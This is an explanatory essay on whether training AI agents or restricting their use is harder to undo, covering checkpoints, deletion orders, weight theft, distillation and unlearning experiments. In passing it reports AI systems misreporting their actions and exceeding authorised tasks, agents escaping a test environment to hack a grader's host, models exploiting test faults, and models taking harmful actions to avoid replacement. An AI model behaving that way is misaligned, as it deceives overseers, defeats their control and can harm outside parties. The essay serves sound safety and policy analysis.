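# Training AI agents or restricting their use: which decision is harder to undo

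## The two decisions and why one is said to be permanent

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task over many steps with little human help. It can search the web, run commands, edit files and check its own results, and it continues until it completes the task or reaches a limit. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all sell agents, mostly for programming and research. A company worried about what an agent might do unsupervised can either decline to train the model for long tasks, so that the skill stays weak, or train it fully and then restrict its use.

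How much caution each decision deserves depends largely on how easily the company can undo it. According to one argument, training is clearly harder to undo, because a model permanently keeps the skills it learns, while the company can change a rule about the model's use at any time.

### How a model acquires a skill

A language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called its weights. A computer uses the weights and the text it receives to calculate what should come next. Everything the model can do depends on those numbers, and an ordinary model has no separate part for chemistry or for debugging programs. The weights are stored as a file, and anyone with a copy can run the model on their own machines and train it further without asking the company that made it.

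Training sets the values of the weights in stages. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, a textbook by Roitman (2026), covers pretraining, then a "mid-training" stage that prepares the model for what follows, then supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In pretraining, an algorithm processes an enormous amount of text, adjusting the weights after each passage to make the model better at predicting the next fragment of a word. Fine-tuning is further training on a comparatively small amount of data, which in supervised fine-tuning consists of examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a program or a grader scores the attempt, and the algorithm changes the weights to make whatever led to a high score more likely.

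Agentic training is mostly reinforcement learning on tasks with many steps, such as repairing a large program until its tests pass. It works best where a computer can check the results. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, credits reinforcement learning with the gains in coding and mathematics and says it is hard to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. When METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful.

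Pretraining and agentic training can overlap. In *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (2026), researchers tested their own model at five successive stages of pretraining. The first two stages contained no records of agents at work. From the third stage on, the researchers added such records and increased the amount of text the model could handle at once from 32,000 word fragments to 128,000 and then 256,000. A developer who skips reinforcement learning but pretrains on this kind of material is still doing some agentic training.

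Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training, and can return to an earlier one if they dislike the result of a later stage. They can also keep some new skills separate from the main weights. In *WeAct* (2026), researchers froze a model and trained each skill as an adapter, a small additional set of weights that the agent switches on when it needs it. Deleting an adapter leaves the original model unchanged. It is unclear whether this would work for the broad competence that long reinforcement learning produces. *On the Structural Limitations of Weight-Based Neural Adaptation* (2026) compares reversible and irreversible ways of adapting a model, but its experiments leave out long-horizon reinforcement learning.

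### From a model to an agent

Weights do nothing on their own. To make an agent, a developer surrounds the model with software called a scaffold or harness. The software sends the model a description of the task and the available tools. The model produces text that includes a command, and the software runs the command and adds the result to the text. This repeats until the model reports that it has finished or reaches a limit on time or text. Claude Code and Codex are commercial products of this type.

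Part of an agent's ability comes from the software around the model rather than from the model's weights. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI launched in September 2026, scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a test made of unfamiliar puzzle environments, with the neutral harness that the test's organisers provide. With a harness that used OpenAI's own features, it scored 99.9%, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. A developer can withdraw the software and so remove the ability it adds, but this gives limited protection once somebody else has the weights, because a basic scaffold takes little programming.

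The usual measure of agentic capability is METR's time horizon. METR pays professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR then runs an agent on each task six times and fits a curve to the results. The fitted chance of success is 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k), where t is the time a human expert needs for the task and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The number h is the 50% time horizon, because the chance of success is one half when t = h. It measures how difficult the tasks are for people. An agent with a ten-hour horizon does not work for ten hours, since agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete.

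In 2025 *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the paper that introduced the measure, put OpenAI's model o3 at about 110 minutes. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), relying on The Information's account of METR's latest update, reports that by November 2026 the strongest models, including GPT-6 Astra, could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. That figure is very uncertain. Since May METR has warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable with the task set it was then using, because only 31 of its 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more (METR, 2026). The human times are also noisy. METR (2026) estimated in March that correcting for this might lower the 50% horizons of leading models by about 30%, but could not exclude anything from no reduction to 60%. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026)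 found that a systematic error in those times could move a horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, although it hardly changed the speed of growth. Some models also cheat by exploiting faults in the test environment. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model did this more often than any public model METR had run on the same scaffold, and its score depended heavily on how METR counted those attempts.

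### Limits on use

A deployment limit restricts how people use a finished model without changing its weights. The bluntest limits are on access, as when a company offers the model only to its own staff or to customers it has vetted. In early November 2026, for example, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was open only to selected cybersecurity teams, as the Turkish site Tamindir reported in *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*. A company can also restrict an agent's tools, such as by giving it a copy of a database but no internet connection, or by letting it draft an email that a person has to send. Caps on time or spending keep tasks short. Filters, which are often smaller models, block requests and answers on forbidden subjects. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues would rather companies built systems without agency, but in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) they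 also propose a more ambitious filter, a trustworthy second AI that estimates the probability of harm from each action an agent proposes and stops the dangerous ones.

A limit on use doesn't change a model's weights, so it can hide a skill without reducing it. In November, the research firm SemiAnalysis published a benchmark of long professional tasks on which the best model scored just 12% (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026, *GDPx*). SemiAnalysis attributes part of the low scores of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra to their safety filters. According to Tamindir, Astra rises from third place to first, with no retraining, when the three fields where the filters intervened (cybersecurity, biology and alignment) are left out.

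### The argument for more caution in training

With these terms in place, the argument takes four lines.

1. A skill that a developer has trained into a model stays in its weights.
2. A developer can change limits on use at will.
3. Under uncertainty, people should take more care over a step they cannot take back than over one they can.
4. Therefore a developer should be more cautious in deciding what to train than in deciding what use to allow.

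Premise 3 is the least controversial. Bengio and colleagues appeal to a related idea, the precautionary principle, under which one should evaluate a risk before taking it if the harm would be extremely severe and nobody can tell how likely it is. Economists have a formal version, in which one can calculate the value of keeping a choice open.

The uncertainty that premise 3 depends on does exist. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed, unaided, 46% of its research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight, up from 23% and 13% in March. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* estimates that the tasks agents can complete with 80% success, rather than 50%, are about 16 minutes long at OpenAI and nine at Google. He calculates that benchmark-based estimates, also at 80%, are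 33 and 41 times as long. His OpenAI figure includes his own upward adjustment for ambiguous assignments and faulty tools. Requiring 80% success shortens the estimates, but it does not explain the gap between them, because both use that standard. A developer deciding whether to train for longer tasks therefore does not know, to within a factor of ten, what its present agents can do alone in real work.

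Premise 1 is harder to assess because "stays" can mean two things. It may mean that nobody can remove the skill from a given set of weights while keeping the rest of what the model has learned, which is a question for experiments on removal. Or it may mean that the developer is stuck with a skilled model, which does not follow. The developer still has the checkpoint from before the agentic training and can go back to it, losing everything the later training added. But the developer cannot reach copies that other people hold. Those people might have stolen the weights, downloaded them after the company published them, or used the model's answers to train a model of their own (distillation).

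Premise 2 has the same weakness. A company that runs a model on its own servers can turn a filter on or off in an afternoon, but once it publishes the weights, anyone can run the model without the filter. Both premises therefore depend on who has a copy of the weights, which the short form of the argument leaves out.

### Four acts instead of two

The comparison is also flawed because training is something a developer does on certain dates, while a limit on use is a standing condition that the developer can loosen or tighten. People who call training permanent and limits flexible are comparing a move in one direction, towards more autonomy, with the freedom to move in both. A fair comparison would cover four acts: training for more autonomy, training for less, loosening limits and tightening them.

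| Act | What reversing it takes | What reversal does not bring back |
|---|---|---|
| Training the model for long tasks | Removing the skill from the weights, or returning to an earlier checkpoint and withdrawing the later model | Copies of the weights in other hands; models that others distilled from it |
| Not training it | Training it later, starting from a saved checkpoint | The time in between, and the work the agent would have done |
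| Loosening limits on use | Restoring the filter, or taking back tools and access; after publication of the weights, recalling every copy | Harm in the meantime; copies and distilled models |
| Tightening limits on use | Lifting the limit again | Use that customers went without, and perhaps the customers |

Training a system and loosening the limits on its use both give it more autonomy, so they are the natural pair to compare, and the table does not show which is harder to reverse. Suppose a developer saves a checkpoint in March, spends the spring on agentic training and discovers in September that the new model deceives its users. If the model has never left the company's servers, the developer can stop running it and return to the March checkpoint, losing some months and the money spent on training. If the developer published the weights in July, it cannot undo the release, because other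 people can have copies. Publishing the weights was the most complete loosening of limits on use available. Training made that possible but did not itself give anyone else a copy.

Training a skill into a model can still cause harm even if the company restricts the model's use, because thieves could steal the weights and get the skill with them. Leaving the skill out of training avoids that risk. The company would also have to notice the problem before it loosened the restrictions.

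Declining to train an agent and tightening restrictions on it both limit its autonomy, and a developer can reverse either decision, though refusing to train sounds more final than setting a filter. A developer who declines in March can train in June from the same checkpoint, perhaps with better methods. The developer cannot recover the lost months, and a competitor may have trained in the meantime. Someone who wants to keep options open still has a reason to prefer not training, because both paths remain available from the March checkpoint. After training, undoing it may depend on a removal method that works or on there being no copies of the trained model.

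Deciding not to train AI agents offers limited protection because the decision does not bind anyone in the future. The developer has to make it again whenever a new budget, a new chief executive or a rival's product reopens the question, and deciding to train even once ends the protection.

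## What can be undone after a model has been trained

A developer that trains a model for long tasks and later regrets it has more to withdraw than the finished weights. It also has earlier checkpoints and knows the mixture of data, practice tasks, scoring programs and settings that produced the skill. Outsiders may have copies of the weights or models distilled from it. Once the results are public, rivals also know that the method works.

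| What training leaves behind | Who can withdraw it | What that costs or leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Weights on the developer's servers | The developer, by deleting every copy | The money spent on training, and any product that depends on the model |
| Earlier checkpoints | The developer | The cheap way back; after deletion it has to start from scratch |
| Published weights | Nobody; the publisher can only stop offering them | Every copy that people have already downloaded |
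| Stolen weights | Nobody, unless investigators find every copy | Whatever the thief has passed on |
| Models distilled from the original's answers | Only the companies that trained them | The original developer can close accounts, but cannot take back answers |
| The recipe | Nobody completely; the developer can destroy its own code and notes | What employees remember, and what they have published |
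| Public knowledge that the method works | Nobody | Everything |

A developer with the only copy of a model can delete it. Training becomes permanent when copies are outside the developer's control, when people can repeat the training process, or when the developer is unwilling to delete the model.

### When the developer has the only copy

To delete a model, the developer has to find and delete all of its files. These include the final weights, checkpoints, backups, copies on the machines that serve customers and perhaps copies at a cloud company that resells the model. If engineers trained a successor on sample answers the model wrote, they also distilled part of its skill into the successor, and deleting the original does not remove it.

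Returning to a checkpoint is less drastic than deleting the model entirely. Suppose pretraining cost $300 million, agentic training $100 million and a last round of safety training $20 million (the figures are invented). Deleting everything writes off $420 million. Returning to the pretrained model writes off $120 million, and the developer then has to pay for safety training again before it can sell the older model. The developer also loses unrelated improvements, because every round of training changes the same weights. If the agentic stage also made the model a better writer, no checkpoint contains the better writing without the agentic skill. Unlearning is meant to remove the skill while keeping the writing, and the next section covers experiments on it.

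OpenAI did something close to this in September 2026, when it shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra. It did so because the new model sometimes misreported its actions in internal tests and went beyond its authorised tasks without checking back, as Rai reported in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (2026). The company hopes to build future GPT-6 models from the same base model, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted*. A base model is normally the weights after pretraining, so OpenAI would keep that stage and redo the later ones. It gave up a model that wrote better than GPT-6 Astra and handled complex jobs on its own, but GPT-6 Astra was already on the market, which must have made the decision easier.

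Shelving a release doesn't delete the model, so OpenAI can go on running GPT-6.1 Astra, and a thief could still take it. Going back to the base model helps only if the fault arose after pretraining, and OpenAI was still investigating the cause when it cancelled the launch. If the pretraining data included records of agents at work, as in the pretraining experiment described earlier, the base model already has some agentic skill. OpenAI objected to the model's conduct. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that there is a trade-off between respecting boundaries and continuing to work when a task gets hard. The case is good evidence that a developer can pull back an unreleased model without unacceptable losses, but weak evidence that it would do so merely because a model was too capable.

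### Orders to delete a model

US regulators have forced companies to delete models, and the best-documented case is Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app called Ever and used its customers' pictures to develop face-recognition models. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, alleged that Everalbum had promised to leave face recognition off unless users chose it, but turned it on automatically for everyone outside three US states and the European Union. The FTC also alleged that the company kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts.

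The settlement became final in May 2021. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* gave Everalbum 90 days to delete "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part" with its users' biometric data. The company then had to confirm the deletion in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury. The words "in part" extend the order to models trained on a mixture of Ever photos and other pictures. Deleting only the photos would have achieved little. *No Retroactive Cure for Infringement during Training* (2026), a paper on unlawfully acquired training data, explains that training spreads the influence of the data throughout a model's parameters, so a company that destroys the data keeps the capability it gained.

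Everalbum, by then renamed Paravision, told the FTC in January 2022 that it had deleted the models, according to Mintz's *Algorithmic Disgorgement* (2024), a law firm's survey of such orders. But Paravision could still recognise faces. In Biometric Update's *FTC declares facial recognition surveillance tech dangerous, warns against federal privacy pre-emption*, a company representative said that Paravision had released a new model in September 2020 that used no data from Ever's customers. That was four months before the FTC announced its complaint. Paravision still had its engineers and methods, and it found other data. The order made it delete models it had already replaced, and the only evidence that the replacement didn't depend on the old data is the company's own statement.

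In *The Law of Stop*, a study of legal powers to halt machines and software, Perez (2026) points out that an outsider cannot readily confirm that a model has been deleted, because people can copy weights quickly and further training can make a derived model hard to recognise. In his view, deletion orders depend on the company's own sworn statement. The FTC had somewhat more evidence available in the Everalbum case, since it could demand records within ten days and interview employees, but neither power would reveal a file that someone had taken home. Everalbum could also keep models it needed as evidence in a lawsuit if it told the FTC which ones and why, so a lawful copy could remain after the deadline.

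Deleting a model doesn't stop a company from buying another. When the FTC acted against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose face-recognition system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters, it required the company to delete the images and the models derived from them. As Perez describes, the order also barred Rite Aid from using any face-recognition system in its shops for five years, evidently because the FTC saw a need to limit future use as well.

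No one can count on such orders, either. Mintz lists five settlements with deletion terms between 2019 and 2023. The FTC based them on how companies had collected data or, in Rite Aid's case, used the system, never on the danger of a skill itself. At the time of the Everalbum case, FTC commissioner Rohit Chopra complained that earlier settlements had let Google and Facebook keep algorithms they had improved with illegally obtained data. In 2026 Law360 reported signs that the agency was moving away from the remedy. The FTC's settlement with the dating companies OkCupid and Match over allegedly deceptive data practices doesn't require them to delete any data.

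### Why developers keep models they no longer use

A company that no longer trusts a model can store it instead of deleting it. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (2023), a study of copyright law, compares the two as court remedies. If a court has already permanently banned the use of a model, destroying it adds little except that the decision can no longer be reversed, and it wastes all the computing used to train the model. The company could use a stored model again if the law changed or the copyright owners agreed to a licence.

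Storage is also cheap. Kimi K3, a very large model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they take up 2.8 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Serving a model to the public is the expensive part, because it ties up powerful computers.

Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) commits the company to preserving the weights of every model it has released, and of every model it puts to significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic made this commitment partly because some customers are attached to particular models and researchers can learn from old ones. In fictional test scenarios, some Claude models had also taken harmful actions to avoid replacement when they had no other recourse, and Anthropic hopes that preservation will make replacement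 less alarming to them. The most speculative reason is that models might have interests that deserve moral weight. The company also wants to avoid "irreversibly closing any doors". It retired Claude Opus 3 under this policy on 5 January 2026, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*.

The argument for caution in training applies here too, but the irreversible step is deletion. Keeping the weights preserves the company's choices, including for a later management with a different view of the risks, and the weights could be stolen. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the blogger thezvi assumes that Anthropic was already keeping its weights, and notes that its promise to do so lasts only as long as the company does. He would like Anthropic to commit to handing the weights to another custodian if it closes before it is safe to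 publish them.

Anthropic's promise to preserve a model takes effect when the company releases the model or starts relying on it internally. Training alone does not trigger it, so Anthropic remains free to delete an alarming experiment that it has tested only briefly and never released.

### Copies the developer cannot recall

A court could not recall published weights any more easily than the developer could. Perez explains that an order to one party to delete a file can leave everyone else's copies intact.

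Kimi K3 shows that the irreversible step can come after a model has been trained and launched. Moonshot presented a preview on 16 July and planned to publish the full weights on 27 July, according to ASCII.jp's *中国AI「Kimi K3」、Fableを蒸留？* (2026). Between those dates, customers were already using the model on Moonshot's own computers, but the company could still have cancelled publication and kept control of the weights, with some embarrassment.

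Theft has the same effect as publication, except that the developer doesn't choose it and may not notice it, because a thief copies the weights and leaves the originals in place. In July 2026 OpenAI agents escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They seem to have been looking mainly for information about the program that was grading them. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later, as Perez recounts. If the intruders had been thieves after a developer's unpublished weights, the victim would not have known whom to ask for them back. Limits on use do not remove the risk of theft, and this risk is the strongest reason to treat training as a step that may be permanent. A developer can reduce the risk with better security or by deleting weights it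 doesn't need, but neither helps after a theft.

Distillation needs no access to the weights, only a large number of the model's answers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers (Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax) of collecting such answers on an industrial scale. It counted over 16 million exchanges with Claude through more than 24,000 fake accounts, and attributed over 3.4 million of the exchanges to Moonshot, according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could plausibly reach, so volume alone would not identify most of the fake accounts. In April, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic began to share information about unauthorised copying. They can use it to block accounts, but they can't take back the answers that others have already collected.

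### The dispute over Kimi K3

On 22 July Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that the US government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to develop K3. He claimed that Moonshot had built an internal platform that switched between several ways of reaching American models to avoid detection. If he was right, anyone would soon be able to download a skill that Anthropic had sold only as a service.

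Some outside evidence suggested a link with Claude. Users shared a screenshot in which K3 called itself Claude, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, published a statistical analysis in which K3 did so in a significant share of its answers. But this doesn't identify Fable as the source, because older Claude models or Claude conversations posted online could have had the same effect.

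Many researchers doubted the claim that Kimi K3 was distilled from Claude Fable. Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that they pointed to the lack of evidence, and that some stressed K3's own technical innovations. The main objection was that there had been too little time. Punto Informatico's *Kimi K3 ha distillato Claude Fable?* reported that Braden Hancock of the Laude Institute argued that Fable had been publicly available only since 1 July, and that nobody could collect so much data, train a model and release it in two weeks.

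His dates leave out an earlier release. According to Perez, Anthropic first opened Fable 5 to the public on 9 June and withdrew it three days later after a US export-control order. Moonshot could have begun collecting answers 37 days before it announced K3, although the public had access only for the first three of those days and again from 1 July. That is still far too short to build a model of 2.8 trillion parameters around Fable's answers, but it might have been enough for a late round of fine-tuning on an otherwise finished model. The objection is strong against the idea that K3 is a copy of Fable, but weaker against what Kratsios said, which was only that Moonshot had distilled Fable "for the development of" K3.

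Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute objected more generally that distillation mostly passes on a model's style, which would explain why a distilled model might call itself Claude, and does much less to pass on advanced skills. He argued that those skills require reinforcement learning on an enormous scale, which would be too slow and expensive to run through another company's paid service. If distillation were enough, he added, everyone could have made a K3. Developers build agentic capability mainly with reinforcement learning, so if he is right, selling access to an agent gives away less of its skill than it would if the White House claim were correct. *Punto Informatico* concluded that Moonshot probably did use distillation, but on models older than Fable. Elon Musk has testified that his AI company distilled OpenAI's models to develop Grok, and he called the practice common in the industry.

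Restrictions on use also affect what a rival can distil. The public version of Fable 5 passed requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model, as Perez describes. Where the filter worked, a rival collecting answers in those fields would have received the weaker model's. The US government had ordered Fable 5's June suspension because somebody had demonstrated a way around the filter, so the protection was incomplete. Even so, a developer keeps some control over what rivals can distil from a model after training it.

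### Recipes and the knowledge that a method works

If Lambert is right that rivals cannot simply copy the advanced skills, they would have to repeat the training to get them. A company needs the training recipe, people who understand it and a great many computers to do that. A developer can keep its code secret, and can destroy it along with the weights. But the engineers still know which practice tasks worked and which experiments failed, and some of them will change employers. Much of the general method is already public, since textbooks teach the stages of agentic training.

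Unlike published or distilled copies, a training recipe can outlast a model that nobody outside the company has ever used. A recipe is less useful than a copy of the weights, which provides the model's skill right away, because anyone with only the recipe has to pay for a training run and wait for it to finish. Deleting a model whose recipe survives therefore only delays the skill's return. If the developer also kept the pretrained checkpoint, the delay is only as long as the later stages of training.

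The delay is longer for a rival without enough computers, which is one reason governments try to control the supply of chips. Kratsios also accused Moonshot of obtaining servers with advanced Nvidia chips that US export rules keep from China, and of using more of them in Thailand. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology has proposed requiring data centres to identify customers who carry out large training runs and report what those customers are doing. Such a rule could slow down people who already know how to train the model, even if the original developer had deleted everything.

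The knowledge that a method works spreads most easily, because rivals can learn from a published test score that investing in it would not be a waste of money. A developer that trained an agent in secret, disliked the result and deleted it could keep this knowledge from spreading if its employees stayed quiet. Deleting the agent after announcing the result would not stop the spread. How much one company's announcement matters depends on how close the others already are. Hancock thinks Americans underestimate the technical ability of Chinese teams, and expects that if American models stopped improving, Chinese progress would slow down but continue.

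## Testing whether a trained skill can be removed from a model

If developers could remove one skill from a model without affecting the rest, they would have little reason to treat training as permanent. Researchers have published many unlearning methods that aim to do this, but they have tested most of them on facts and very few on skills, so the evidence on agentic capability is indirect.

### How unlearning works

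Most unlearning is a kind of fine-tuning. The researcher collects a forget set, made of text on the unwanted subject, and a retain set, made of text the model should go on handling well. Ordinary training lowers the loss, a number that is high when the model predicts the next fragment of a word badly. Gradient difference, one of the simplest methods, raises the loss on the forget set while lowering it on the retain set. The algorithm changes the weights to minimise

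−(loss on the forget set) + α × (loss on the retain set)

where α sets how strongly the retain set counts. If α is zero, nothing protects the model's other abilities, and it can end up writing badly about everything.

RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) targets a model's activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer produces and passes to the next as the model processes text. It trains the model's weights so that text on the unwanted subject produces activations pointing in a random direction, which later layers cannot use, while ordinary text produces nearly the same activations as before. The team that introduced RMU tested it with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on knowledge that could help someone make weapons or break into computers. According to a survey by Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, RMU lowered the score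 of Zephyr-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, on the biology and cybersecurity questions and largely preserved its score on MMLU, a broad exam.

A low score is weak evidence of removal, though, because fine-tuning can lower it either by erasing the information or by training the model not to produce it. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) cites earlier work in which supposedly unlearned information was still in the weights. Researchers extracted it from one model just by changing the format of the questions, and others got past RMU with hand-written prompts.

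Deeb and Roger also defined removal exactly. Their definition applies to answers that nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. Unlearning has removed the answer if, apart from random variation between training runs, the final weights would have been the same had the other year been correct. In the notation of information theory, I(U(θ); Y) = 0, where Y is the answer, θ is the trained weights and U(θ) is the weights after unlearning. Nobody could then work out the answer from the weights by any method. No one can check this directly on a real model, so they designed a test that approximates it.

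### The retraining test

The test uses unrelated facts, such as the year Juan Carlos I became King of Spain and the year Pac-Man came out, so that learning some of them doesn't help a model work out the others. The researchers apply unlearning to all the facts, then retrain the model on four fifths of them and test it on the remaining fifth. If the score on that fifth goes up, the answers must have still been in the weights, and unlearning had only suppressed them.

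Deeb and Roger ran most of their experiments on Meta's Llama 3 8B. They used four collections of facts: historical events and their years, exam questions from MMLU, a cut-down version of WMDP, and invented people with invented birthdays. They divided each collection into five splits of 157 facts, retrained on four (628 facts) and tested on the fifth. They unlearned from plain sentences but retrained and tested with multiple-choice questions, so that a change of wording could not explain the result. They also limited the strength of the unlearning to avoid ruining the model, and in the main results, accuracy on the retained material fell by no more than 5%. They tried several learning rates for the retraining, kept the most successful, and averaged over two different held-out splits, which leaves a sampling error of at most about 5.5 percentage points either way.

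They measure unlearning's failure by the recovery rate, which is the unlearned model's accuracy on the held-out facts after retraining, divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. For facts learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with each of the three methods they tried (gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers). Even when they strengthened RMU until accuracy on the retained material fell to 25%, retraining still brought back most of the historical dates. They also tested a model that other researchers had treated to resist fine-tuning, and recovered as much from it as from the untreated original.

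A high recovery rate is close to proof that the unlearning had hidden the facts. A low rate is weaker evidence that they were removed, since retraining might fail to reach facts hidden in separate places, such as different layers. Deeb and Roger tested a difficult case by building a model to withhold some people's birthdays but still give others'. Retraining quickly raised its accuracy on the withheld birthdays from 35% to 83%. They note that this hiding was artificial and that natural cases might differ.

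### Facts added by fine-tuning

The invented birthdays gave a different result. They could not have appeared in any model's pretraining data, so Deeb and Roger first taught them to Llama by fine-tuning and then tried to remove them by unlearning. The recovery rate was below 35% after gradient difference or training on wrong answers, but it was still high after RMU.

With a recovery rate below 35%, the unlearning seems to have removed nearly everything. Deeb and Roger also gave the retraining to a model that had never learned the birthdays, and its best accuracy was 31.2%, a little above the 25% expected from guessing. If the model that had learned them scored close to 100%, a model with no knowledge of the birthdays would have a recovery rate of about a third. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes fairly superficial changes that are easy to reverse.

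This result comes from only one data set, and an earlier version of that data set gave the opposite answer. In the earlier version, some of the invented people shared a name but had different birthdays, and retraining did recover the information. Deeb and Roger found the mistake after a reviewer asked about it. Because removing a few duplicate names reversed the conclusion, the experiment needs to be repeated on other data before a developer relies on it.

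### From facts to agentic skill

The birthday result is weak evidence that developers could undo agentic training, even though that training comes mostly after pretraining. The birthdays were a few hundred isolated sentences, whereas reinforcement learning on long tasks changes the weights over an enormous number of attempts and builds on planning and coding ability that the model already had. The removal method also matters, since RMU failed even on the birthdays.

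A larger problem is that the retraining test does not work for skills. Deeb and Roger acknowledge this, using coding as their example, and they removed skill-based questions from WMDP before using it. Their test requires facts that are independent, so that learning some does not help a model guess the others. But a model that practises repairing four programs gets better at repairing a fifth, whether or not it ever had the skill before. A higher score after retraining could therefore mean either that the skill had survived or that the model had just learned it.

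It is also hard to choose the forget set. Suppose a developer wants a model that can write a function on request but can't spend two days rebuilding a program on its own. The long job consists of the same reading, coding and error-checking as the short one. Gradient difference would then raise the loss on some text while lowering it on nearly identical text, and would most likely leave a model that either keeps much of the long-task skill or codes badly.

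No published experiment seems to have taken a model trained with reinforcement learning on long tasks, made it unlearn that skill, and retrained it to see how much came back. Xu and colleagues, who reviewed the literature up to 25 August 2026, found three studies that test unlearning in agents themselves. One removes medical information from a model and its memory, another checks what can still leak from an agent's memory after somebody deletes a record, and only a method called ToolDelete removes something a model has learned to do. The term "agent unlearning" does not always mean removing a skill. *Can Agents Truly Forget?* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses it for removing private facts from an agent's weights, memory and tool calls, and tests this with 200 invented authors.

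*Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools* (2026) found that a model that could no longer recall an unlearned fact could recover it when deployed as an agent with tools. An agent that has lost a skill might similarly recover it by reading a manual, and testing the model without its tools would miss this.

### Making a model forget a tool

The closest evidence is a method called ToolDelete, from *Tool Unlearning for Tool-Augmented LLMs* (Cheng and Amiri, 2025). Cheng and Amiri took three public models of about seven billion parameters that other researchers had trained to use software tools, and tried to make each forget some of those tools. They gave requests involving the tools to be forgotten to the version of the model from before its tool training and recorded its answers. They then trained the tool-using model to prefer those answers for such requests, while continuing to train it normally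 on the tools it was supposed to keep. Finally, they adjusted the model's weights arithmetically to protect its general ability.

The scores below are for ToolAlpaca, a model trained on 495 tools, after Cheng and Amiri removed a fifth of them.

| Model | Tools to forget | Tools to keep | General tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 75.7 | 73.1 | 24.1 |
| Retrained without the forgotten tools | 38.5 | 71.8 | 21.3 |
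| Gradient ascent (no retain set) | 34.6 | 51.4 | 14.5 |
| ToolDelete, preference-training version | 28.7 | 75.1 | 23.1 |

Another of the paper's tables gives a different figure, 73.3, for the tools to keep, but the pattern is clear. ToolDelete lowered the score on the unwanted tools with little harm to anything else, and on average took about a quarter of the time needed for retraining. Gradient ascent also lowered that score but badly hurt performance on everything else.

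The retrained model had never practised the forgotten tools, yet it scored 38.5 on them, presumably because practice with other tools carries over. ToolDelete scored about ten points lower, so the model had probably learned to avoid those tools, which is a sign of suppression. Cheng and Amiri also ran a statistical test for traces of the forgotten tools. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, it flagged 14% of cases after ToolDelete and 15% after retraining, so it did not distinguish the two. But the test examines only the model's responses as they are. Cheng and Amiri did not train the ToolDelete model further to see whether it could use the tools again, and they leave protection against relearning to future work.

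Even convincingly removing a model's ability to call one service correctly would be far from removing its agentic capability. A developer can list the requests that involve calling that service, but can't make a similar list for a skill as broad as deciding what to do next over several hours.

### Copying the model without the skill

Methods that use more computation hold up better against retraining. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) begins with an experiment that shows how misleading a model's outputs can be. The researchers trained a small model of 100 million parameters on equal amounts of English and Korean, and another of the same design on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only one until their outputs were almost the same. On any ordinary test, the bilingual model would have seemed never to have been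 trained on Korean. But when the researchers fine-tuned both models on Korean text, the bilingual model learned the language much faster than the English-only one.

They also trained a blank model, with random weights, to imitate the English-only one. It relearned Korean about as slowly as the model it had copied. A model trained this way learns only from the original's outputs, so it doesn't pick up skills that the original has but never shows. Lee and colleagues turned this into a method in which they first unlearn the skill, by any of the usual methods, and then distil the result into a blank model. Rivals can use distillation to copy a skill from a model's answers, but here distillation doesn't pass the skill on, provided the unlearned model no longer shows it.

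Starting from a blank model costs nearly as much as pretraining. Their cheaper version, UNDO (unlearn, noise, distil on outputs), damages the unlearned model and then repairs it:

damaged weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × random noise

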